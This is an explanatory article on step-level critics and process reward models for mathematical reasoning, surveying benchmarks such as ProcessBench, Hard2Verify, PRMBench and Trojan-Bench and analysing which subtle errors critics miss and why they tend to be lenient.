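# Subtle logical errors that step-level reasoning critics miss

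## What does a step-level critic do, and what makes an error subtle?

A step-level critic is a model that reads a chain of reasoning one step at a time and marks each step right or wrong. The reasoning usually comes from a language model and is usually about mathematics, where experts can mostly settle whether a step follows from the ones before it. Developers use critics to pick the best of many attempted solutions, to reward good reasoning during training, and to point human readers towards mistakes. Each of these uses goes wrong if the critic accepts a flawed step.

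### Cutting a solution into steps

A step is the stretch of text that a critic judges as one unit, and it has no agreed length. Solutions are usually split at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this unreliable when building *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the errors. Some models broke up their text so often that a single step made no complete point, while others put several inferences in one long paragraph. The team deleted every line break, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

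Other groups divide solutions into steps differently. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told the solving models to wrap each step in tags as they wrote. *PRPO* (2026) starts a new step where the model's uncertainty about its next word jumps. The choice matters because a single verdict on a paragraph with four claims does not show which claim is bad, and a fragment like "we now simplify" gives the critic nothing to judge.

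### What goes in and what comes out

For each step the critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) writes this as

$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$$

where $p$ is the problem, $\tau_{1:i-1}$ the steps so far, $\tau_i$ the step under judgment and $r_i$ the critic's output. What sort of thing $r_i$ is depends on the critic.

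A process reward model (PRM) is trained to give each step a numerical score, with no written explanation. The score typically represents the probability that the step is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had their PRM make one prediction at the end of each step, so a single pass over the solution produced every score. They then multiplied the scores to rate the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and a single step at 0.1 keeps the total at or below 0.1. Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold. Pandit and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that a PRM's measured performance could vary considerably with the choice.

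A generative critic is a language model that writes out its assessment of the steps before giving a verdict. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe this as "think" and then "judge", with the verdict depending on both the critique and the solution. No special training is necessary. Pandit and colleagues gave ordinary language models the problem and all the numbered steps, and asked them to reason about each step and finish with a line of yeses and noes. A written critique lets a reader see what the suspected error is, which a score of 0.3 does not, and a generative critic can write more about a hard step. Early process reward models only produced scores, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a later move towards models that write out their judgments.

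Judging whether a step is "correct" is complicated in two ways. First, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, some PRMs estimate the chance that the solution will eventually reach the right final answer rather than whether the step is correct, and a solution can recover from a bad step. Second, it is unclear how to judge the steps that follow a mistake. Suppose a solution computes $x = 2$ where the true value is 3, and then does valid algebra with the 2. Those later steps could be called right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoided the question in *ProcessBench* by setting the first-error task, in which the critic names the earliest flawed step or reports that there is none. Pandit and colleagues counted any step that rests on an earlier mistake as flawed, even if its own logic is sound.

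### Why not have people check, or just check the answer?

People are too slow to check all the text produced in training a reasoning model. *Hard2Verify* contains far less text than that, with only 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, yet grading one took a specialist 90 minutes on average, plus another 63 minutes for review. The longest took up to four hours. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add that once tasks approach expert difficulty, the evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

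A program can easily check a final answer by comparing it with a known one, but a right answer does not show that the steps are right. In *ProcessBench*, among solutions with correct final answers, experts found a flawed step in 3.5 percent of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and in 51.8 percent of those to the hardest olympiad-level set (Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for the pattern probably still applies. A harder problem leaves more room to guess the answer, or to reach it by a route that happens to work. In a proof, the problem statement already gives the conclusion, so only the steps can be graded.

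Proofs can be checked more strictly in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every inference. AI systems now prove famous open problems, often with machine-checked versions. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is fully formulated in Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how two Lean organisations endorsed the proof by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude. But most reasoning that models write still has only informal checks.

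### Where the idea came from

The early work dates from 2022 and 2023, and its models are long obsolete, but it set the terms that researchers still use.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries, including the models' own. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working without them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. The team also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw, and saw no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first. A model may therefore detect a flaw but fail to write a useful critique of it.

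In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of two ways to supervise a reasoning model. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. On grade-school word problems, the two led to similar rates of wrong answers but differed in how often a right answer came with bad reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers had a flawed step in at least 12.4 percent of their correct solutions, against 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. The best figure overall was 3.4 percent, down from 14.0 percent in earlier work. These numbers are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 3.4 percent figure falls to 0 if both raters must agree that a step is flawed, and rises to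 6.8 percent if one rater's objection is enough.

Oddly, reward models trained only on final answers in the same experiments agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels they had learned from. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to the dataset. The warning seems wise because bad steps rarely lead to correct answers on easy problems, so the two kinds of label nearly coincide.

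Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used harder competition problems and far more data. To build the PRM800K dataset, human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in nearly all of them. The team then generated up to 1,860 solutions per test problem and used each reward model to select one. The solution selected with the PRM had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. The PRM beat both a model trained on outcomes and a plain majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

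That result made process supervision popular, but the test counted correct final answers. It shows that step scores help find solutions with correct answers, but does not directly show how many flawed steps the PRM missed. The training data also depended on final answers, since labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to find the PRM's mistakes, but it leaves few examples of flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

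Much of the later work tries to replace the human labellers with a cheaper source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, uses step labels from Lean to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose.

### Blatant errors and subtle ones

Consider the task of finding every real number $x$ with $x^2 + 2x = 5x$, and this solution:

1. Subtract $2x$ from both sides: $x^2 = 3x$.
2. Divide both sides by $x$: $x = 3$.
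3. So the only solution is $x = 3$.

If line 1 had read $x^2 = 7x$, the error would be blatant, because a reader who compared it with the equation in the problem would see the contradiction at once.

The actual error is in line 2, which divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero. Zero is a solution, and the division loses it. Nothing on the page conflicts with line 2. The algebra has the right form, and substituting 3 into the original equation gives 15 on both sides, so even a careful check of the answer won't reveal the mistake. To find it, a reader has to consider $x = 0$, which the solution never mentions.

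We call an error subtle if it contradicts nothing visible on the page, so that finding it takes work beyond reading, such as redoing a calculation, listing the possible cases, looking up the conditions of a theorem or searching for a counterexample. Subtlety has little to do with how advanced the mathematics is. A critic also cannot always judge a line by its wording. For example, line 2 would be valid as written if the problem had asked for a positive number $x$.

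Five kinds of subtle error are common. An *unjustified assertion* is a claim that needs a proof but is given without one, such as "clearly the sum is largest when all the variables are equal"; the claim may be true. A *missing case* occurs when an argument covers only some of the possibilities but draws a conclusion about all of them, as the division by $x$ does. A *circular step* assumes what it is supposed to establish, usually in different words, like a proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational which cites the fact that no fraction squares to 2. A *plausible miscalculation* gives a wrong result of about the right size and shape, such as $17 \times 24 = 418$ (it is 408). A *correct answer with flawed reasoning*, which many papers call a false positive, is a solution with the right final answer but at least one invalid step. For example, if the problem above had asked only for the largest solution,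 the answer 3 would have been right even though line 2 lacked its check.

These kinds of error overlap. For example, one could also describe line 2 as an unjustified assertion that $x$ is not zero. Zheng and colleagues gave the *ProcessBench* annotators a similar list (mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors) but did not ask them to classify the errors they found, judging that task intractable.

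Subtle errors are hard for people to find too. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training and a known correct solution to compare against. Even so, among the flawed solutions to the hardest problems that stayed in the dataset, the first three annotators agreed on the error's location only 47.8 percent of the time. The team discarded about 30 percent of all solutions, mainly because fewer than three of five annotators agreed. This probably removed some of the subtlest errors from the dataset.

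### Counting misses and false alarms

A critic can be wrong by accepting a flawed step (a miss) or rejecting a valid one (a false alarm). The catch rate, which some papers call the true negative rate, is the share of flawed steps that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of valid steps that it rejects.

*Hard2Verify* contains 1,080 valid steps and 780 flawed ones. The table compares two 2025 OpenAI models, used as generative critics, with a hypothetical critic that accepts every step. The counts for the two models are calculated from the rates that Pandit and colleagues report.

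| Critic | Flawed steps caught | Misses | Valid steps accepted | False alarms | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 780 | 1,080 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 110 | 670 | 1,061 | 19 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 614 | 166 | 1,019 | 61 | 78.7% | 5.6% | 87.8% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide how many errors a critic misses. GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 63 percent, but it missed 670 of 780 flawed steps. A critic that never flags an error would score only five points lower.

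Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of a critic, because a critic that accepts every step has an accuracy equal to the share of valid steps. It would score 73.1 percent on PRM800K, where 73.1 percent of the labelled steps are correct, and 95 percent on solutions from a strong model, where perhaps 95 percent of steps are valid. Its catch rate would be zero in both cases. Catch rate alone is also misleading, since a critic can reach 100 percent by rejecting every step.

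Researchers therefore report both rates, or combine them into a score that is low if either rate is very low. Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for *ProcessBench*, and Pandit and colleagues use it too. If $a$ is the share of valid steps accepted and $c$ is the catch rate, the score is $2ac/(a+c)$. A critic that accepts everything scores zero. GPT-4.1 scores 24.7, while the simple average of its two rates is 56.2.

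Under the strict rule about carried-over mistakes, one early mistake can make every step built on it count as flawed, so the 780 flawed steps are not 780 separate mistakes. A critic that catches the early mistake and follows its consequences gets credit for many steps, while one that misses it may lose credit for just as many.

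## Which errors do critics miss most often, and how is this measured?

To measure directly which errors critics miss most often, a test would need natural errors, which models make while trying to solve problems, each labeled with its location and type. None of the main tests has both natural errors and labels for their type. Some use natural errors but label only their location. Others use injected errors, which are deliberately added to correct solutions and have a known type, but critics may not miss these in the same proportions as natural ones.

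### Six tests and their designs

*ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues) and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit and colleagues) use natural errors, as does *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a collection of university-level proofs. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) and *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) use injected errors: OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions so that each contained an error of a chosen type. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) injected errors by hand into correct solutions to make Trojan-Bench, which they present in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*

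| Test | Material | Source of the errors | The critic's task | Critics date from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | 3,400 solutions, grade school to olympiad | Twelve open models of 2024 | Name the first flawed step | 2024 |
| *Hard2Verify* | 200 olympiad solutions, 1,860 steps | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge every step, or name the first flawed one | 2024–2025 |
| *QEDBench* | Over 1,300 proofs of 272 university problems | Five models of 2025 | Grade the whole proof | 2024–2025 |
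| *PRMBench* | 6,216 solutions, 83,456 steps | GPT-4o, on request | Judge every step | 2023–early 2025 |
| *Socratic-PRMBench* | 2,995 solutions | GPT-4o, on request | Judge every step | 2023–2025 |
| Trojan-Bench | 48 solutions to six USA Mathematical Olympiad problems | People, following a marking scheme | Grade the whole proof from 0 to 7 | 2025–2026 |

In *QEDBench* and Trojan-Bench, the model does not judge individual steps, so a missed flaw shows up only as a grade that is too high.

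Before such tests existed, researchers usually rated a PRM as Lightman and colleagues had, by how often it picked a solution with the right answer. Song and colleagues found that a PRM can do well on this measure and still be poor at finding flawed steps. They had seven PRMs each choose among eight solutions to competition problems, and all seven picked a right answer between 72.7 and 75.1 percent of the time. Their scores for finding errors varied far more, from 47.0 to 65.5, and the correlation between the two measures (Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.05. With more PRMs and two more datasets, the correlation rose to 0.28, which is still weak.

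### Natural errors on harder problems

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues took problems from four datasets and chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. In the hardest dataset, 759 of the 1,000 solutions contained errors, because many solutions with right final answers also had bad steps.

The harmonic mean counts a flawed solution as caught only if the critic identifies exactly the right step. Among 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, GPT-4o 61.9 and the best PRM in the original study 56.5. Nearly every critic scored lower on harder problems, but the size of the drop varied widely. Between the grade-school set and the hardest olympiad set, o1-mini fell from 93.2 to 82.4, while Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 to 21.0.

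*Hard2Verify* is even harder. Pandit and colleagues had three of the best models of 2025 solve 80 problems from recent olympiads. Fifty-two annotators then spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. They also marked a step as flawed if it relied on a result without adequate support. Most of the solutions (78.5 percent) are to open-ended problems, where a critic cannot rely on a remembered answer.

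Seven critics from late 2024 and early 2025 have first-error scores on both tests:

| Critic | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 16.0 |

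The models' rankings change between the two benchmarks, as well as their scores. Llama-3.3-70B is third on *ProcessBench* (58.0) and last on *Hard2Verify* (2.5), where it almost always reports that there is no error. The four general-purpose models were helped on *ProcessBench* by a majority vote over eight attempts, but that could hardly account for such a large drop.

The cause is harder to identify because several things changed at once: the problems are more difficult, stronger models wrote the solutions, more of the solutions are proofs, and the annotators applied a stricter standard to unsupported claims. Separate evidence suggests that the solver's strength matters. All three frontier models, when used as critics, caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the two stronger solvers. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. A catch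 rate measured on solutions from 2024 may therefore overstate how well the same critic would do on solutions from 2026.

Newer critics did much better on *Hard2Verify*. On the first-error task, GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Scores also depend on how the question is asked. When Pandit and colleagues asked the critics to judge every step and took the first one marked wrong as the answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini to 62.8, but several weaker models scored lower.

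### University proofs, by field

*QEDBench* also has no breakdown by kind of error, but it has one by field of mathematics. Five models wrote proofs in ten subjects, from differential equations to graph theory. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven models then graded the same proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass.

The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent of them. Much of this is not visible in a judge's overall pass rate, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed proofs partly cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 percent of all proofs, the closest to the experts' rate, but it passed 39.6 percent of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3 percent of those that they passed.

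Judges overrated proofs most in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick gave grades 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis some judges were too harsh, with average errors of −0.15 for Grok 4 and −0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models tend to reward discrete arguments that only look rigorous. That may be right, but different rates of flawed proofs could also explain part of the pattern, because a judge that misses the same share of flaws in every field will inflate grades more where flaws are more common. Some solvers did far worse in combinatorics than in fields that rely on standard calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed on 27.3 percent of the combinatorics problems and 100 percent of those in differential equations.

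### Injected errors, by category

*PRMBench* comes closest to ranking errors by kind. Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain an error from one of eight categories. A ninth category consists of 165 alternative correct solutions and tests whether a critic accepts them.

The score averages two F1 scores, one for recognising valid steps and one for recognising flawed ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a critic's flags that are right, and recall, the share of the relevant steps that it finds. Only about 16 percent of the steps are flawed, so a critic that accepts every step would still score about 46, and random guessing scores 50.

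| Category | 14 PRMs | 7 open models, prompted | 4 proprietary models, prompted | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Circular logic | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Redundancy | 50.5 | 51.0 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Deceptive alteration | 59.5 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 56.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
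| False claim, stated confidently | 64.2 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| False claim | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| No error (alternative solutions) | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 57.7 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 |

Both o1-mini and an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached the best overall score, 68.8. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The near-perfect scores on alternative solutions are unimpressive because a critic that accepts everything would score 100 there.

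Redundancy, circular logic and missing prerequisites are the three weakest categories for PRMs and for proprietary models. They mean rather different things, however.

A redundant step is one that the solution doesn't need. It may still be valid, and Song and colleagues state that redundancy does not affect correctness. A PRM that scores validity should therefore accept such a step. It may also have been trained to do so, since PRM800K has a "neutral" label that often marks redundant steps, and Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they trained their own PRM on that dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 5.4 percent of the redundant steps. The best PRM in this category, with a score of 61.0, was ReasonEval-7B, which was built to score redundancy as well as validity. The low scores here therefore mostly reflect what PRMs were trained to detect, and are weak evidence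 about subtle errors.

The label "circular logic" is also misleading. *PRMBench* uses it for reasoning that returns to an earlier step before going on, as in A, C, A, B. This wastes effort but doesn't necessarily assume the conclusion, so we can learn little from this category about how critics handle steps that are circular in the usual sense.

A solution with a missing prerequisite is flawed because it lacks a premise, assumption or condition that it needs, so its conclusion goes further than the argument allows. Proprietary models score lowest on this category and also trail people by the most here (20.0 points, compared with 10.9 for rules from the wrong domain). The category resembles the unjustified assertions and missing cases described in the previous section. On this evidence, critics notice a false statement more reliably than they notice that a necessary one is missing.

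Two problems limit how far the table can be trusted. The human scores come from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, who each covered three categories with 50 solutions per category. Each category's human score is therefore one person's work, and small differences between these scores mean nothing. Song and colleagues also print two conflicting sets of scores for the Skywork PRMs. On circular logic, for instance, the 7B model has both 62.8 and 41.2. Using the lower figures would reduce the PRM average in that category from 52.9 to 49.9.

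*Socratic-PRMBench* provides a partial check, using different problems and dividing errors more finely, into 20 types. Li and colleagues again found that redundancy was especially hard to detect. The results for omissions are mixed. The best critic, OpenAI's o3-mini of early 2025, scored 73.9 on deductions with an incomplete premise and 81.0 to 83.3 on those with a bad conclusion, in line with *PRMBench*. But GPT-4o scored 73.2 on incomplete premises and only 63.6 on conclusions that contradict known facts. Some critics, but not all, are probably weaker at detecting omissions.

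Results on the same test suggest that how early an error comes also matters. Nearly all the models did worse on errors in restating the problem, splitting it into parts or gathering the relevant facts than on errors in later deductions. In *PRMBench*, PRMs such as Math-Shepherd also did better when the flawed step came later, though proprietary models stayed level. Early errors are common in practice. In *ProcessBench*, many of the first errors in olympiad solutions fall within the first six steps. *Socratic-PRMBench* cannot separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of its kind, because errors in restating a problem nearly always come at the start.

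### Are injected errors like real ones?

Whoever injects an error knows its location and type, so labelling takes little effort and each category can have hundreds of examples. *PRMBench* has about 45 times as many labelled steps as *Hard2Verify*, but people checked only a tenth of the solutions in *PRMBench*. They judged just over 92 percent of the rewrites in that sample to be correct and reasonable. The rest add noise, which matters when categories differ by only two or three points.

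The objection from Pandit and colleagues is that injected errors may not resemble the ones that models make. An example printed by Song and colleagues bears them out. The problem asks for the value of

$$\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right)$$

and the solution correctly reduces this to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$. GPT-4o then inserted a detour that uses the formula for a *sum* of sines, where the problem needs a product. Eight steps in a row carry the label "flawed". Four of them are true: the formula, two correct applications of it, and a remark that the result does not help. A critic that judges each statement by whether it is true would accept those four and lose marks for it. The solution then arrives at the right answer, $\frac{1}{8}$, and its last step comments that "the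 mistake didn't change the value". A solver that had made the mistake unknowingly would not write that.

One example cannot show how common such oddities are, but it suggests that a low score on *PRMBench* may reflect disagreement about labels as well as missed errors, and that a high score may come partly from clues that natural errors don't contain.

Trojan-Bench is an attempt to keep the control and lose the artificiality. Ospanov and colleagues took the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, picked a target grade at random for each new version, and damaged the parts of the proof for which the marking scheme awards the missing points. They measured agreement on the resulting grades with the quadratic weighted kappa:

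$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions to which one grader gave $i$ points and the other $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number we would expect if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Squaring the difference in points makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

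Even when given the reference solution and marking scheme, all 14 models in the main comparison scored below 0.70, which some researchers treat as the minimum for automated scoring in education. Without them, the highest score was 0.53. In a closer analysis of four models from 2025 and 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64 with the usual prompt and a majority vote over 16 gradings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.45, Qwen3.5-27B 0.30 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. The last three gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek gave 0.6 too few.

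Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 inject errors into solutions of the same problems, criticising and revising its own work as it went. Models' agreement with the correct grades was 0.07 lower on average on the handmade set, so errors made by people were somewhat harder to grade than errors made by a model. The difference is tentative because each set has 48 solutions.

These results, published in October 2026, are the most recent of the six. The strongest models at the end of 2026 may do considerably better, given the mathematics AI systems can now produce, but published scores on these tests do not yet show by how much.

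### Outside mathematics

Most of this evidence is about mathematics, but Song and colleagues repeated their procedure on 5,504 solutions in physics, chemistry and biology. PRMs averaged around 55 in each subject, slightly below their 57.7 in mathematics, and they again scored lowest on redundancy and circular logic.

The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, showed the opposite pattern, scoring between 71.1 and 73.7 in the sciences and 68.2 in mathematics. Its higher science scores need not reflect better error detection. About 37 percent of steps in the science solutions are flawed, more than twice the share in the mathematical ones, and a higher share of flawed steps raises the F1 score for finding them even if the critic's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

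Comparing categories within a subject is safer. In mathematics, this PRM scored 13.4 points lower on missing prerequisites than on false claims. In the sciences the difference was only 4 to 7 points, so the weakness on missing prerequisites extends beyond mathematics but is milder there. Li and colleagues point out that fields such as law and medicine often have no definite truth to inject an error against, so the methods described here may not apply to them.

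### How far do the experts agree?

All these scores are computed against human labels, or labels that people have spot-checked, which are assumed to be correct. Experts agree much more often on sound solutions than on flawed ones. In *ProcessBench*, the first three annotators of a sound solution all agreed 95.9 percent of the time on grade-school problems and 80.1 percent on the hardest set. For flawed solutions, where they also had to agree on the error's location, agreement was 66.7 percent on grade-school problems and, as mentioned earlier, 47.8 percent on the hardest set. In a few cases, under 1 percent and mostly at olympiad level, the annotators agreed that every step was correct although the final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was wrong, the experts had missed an error. Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions.

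In Trojan-Bench the two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, which means their squared disagreements came to 24 percent of what chance would produce. They gave exactly the same grade to 58 percent of the solutions and came within one point on 85 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.64 is not directly comparable with the annotators' 0.76, because the models are scored against the final grade and the annotators against each other. An individual expert would probably agree more closely with the final grade, which draws on both opinions, than with a colleague, so the model is probably further behind an expert than the difference between the two scores suggests.

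A coarser scale makes agreement easier. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90 percent on competition proofs that graders simply pass or fail. Even then, a grader has to decide how serious a gap is. On the *QEDBench* scale, a proof gets 0.9 if it leaves something unexplained and 0.75 if it contains a small logical error, and the pass mark falls between the two. A judge who mistakes a real error for an omission will pass a proof that the experts failed, which counts as leniency as much as passing nonsense does.

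The right verdict on a proof can also depend on the intended reader. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two rubrics for each problem. One allows the proof to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the other requires the derivations expected in an undergraduate course. The same proof can be complete under the first and have a gap under the second. The researchers think this is why some models graded complex analysis more harshly than people did. Experts accepted proofs that skipped routine steps in a contour integral, while the models required those steps to be written out.

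## Why do critics accept so many flawed steps?

Some errors are harder to catch than others, but most critics also have a more general fault, which is that they accept too much. On *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues ranked 23 generative critics from strongest to weakest. Down the ranking, the catch rate fell towards zero, while the share of valid steps accepted crept up towards 100 percent. Ten of the critics are shown here:

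| Critic | Valid steps accepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% |

Across critics, the acceptance rate for valid steps varies by 14 points and the catch rate for flawed steps by almost 69, so good critics here differ from bad ones mainly in how often they notice errors.

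GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B have similar catch rates for different reasons. Most of the steps that GPT-4.1 flagged were flawed, so it can detect some errors, but it flags too few steps. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 13.2 percent of the flawed steps and 15.6 percent of the valid ones, so its rejections don't help separate the two. An explanation of leniency therefore has to cover both why critics miss errors and why they accept a step when they find nothing wrong with it.

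PRMs also mostly tend to accept flawed steps. On *PRMBench*, Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5 percent of valid steps but 21.2 percent of flawed ones. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B scored 95.0 and 13.0 percent. GPT-4o, used as a generative critic, was more balanced, at 82.9 and 58.2 percent.

Skywork-7B instead leaned toward rejecting steps, correctly judging 30.1 percent of valid steps and 79.7 percent of flawed ones. This is weak evidence that the PRM is strict, because Song and colleagues report two conflicting sets of scores for it and these rates correspond to the lower set. A different threshold could also make it more lenient. On *Hard2Verify*, Skywork-7B caught only 25.5 percent of flawed steps while rejecting 48.4 percent of valid ones.

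Leniency also inflates the grades of whole proofs. In *QEDBench*, by Gonzalez and colleagues, experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs, while GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2 percent. Of the flawed proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8 percent. Together, these rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91 percent of the sound proofs and Llama 4 Maverick about 98 percent. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term "agreeableness bias" for this pattern of accepting correct work at a high rate and rejecting wrong work at a low rate.

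Models from 2026 show the same pattern. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs graded by experts. The open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often on average, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026), frontier judges tested in September 2026 caught contradictions, sign errors and deleted cases well but still missed some planted errors, more often in research-level texts.

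### Being unable to solve the problem

A critic that couldn't have solved a problem may not see where a solution goes wrong. Pandit and colleagues note that their ranking of critics roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a model may need some of that ability to check solutions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this more directly. They had 15 models, 14 of them open, solve problems and judge each other's solutions. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. Better solvers were better critics, as measured by the average of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics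 problems, this average levelled off at about 65 percent as solving ability increased, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend of critics missing more errors as problems got harder, as would be expected if inability to solve were the main cause of leniency. They did find that critics rejected more correct solutions to hard problems. The critics often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one given, so a critic with a wrong answer would reject a right one. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1 percent of the critiques that rejected correct solutions to hard problems. In these tests, failing to solve the problem led to false alarms more clearly than to misses. The result may not carry over to proofs, which often have no final answer to compare.

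Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge its own solutions. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The team concluded that a critic may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. Let $s$ be the share of valid steps in a solution, $a$ the share of valid steps that the critic accepts, and $c$ its catch rate. The share of steps it judges correctly is

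$$v = sa + (1-s)c$$

A critic that accepts everything has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, so $v = s$. It judges as many steps correctly as the solver wrote correctly, without checking anything. To do better, a critic only has to reject more flawed steps than valid ones. On a solution in which half the steps are valid, a critic with Claude Sonnet 4's overall rates would judge 71 percent of the steps correctly while missing 56 percent of the flawed ones.

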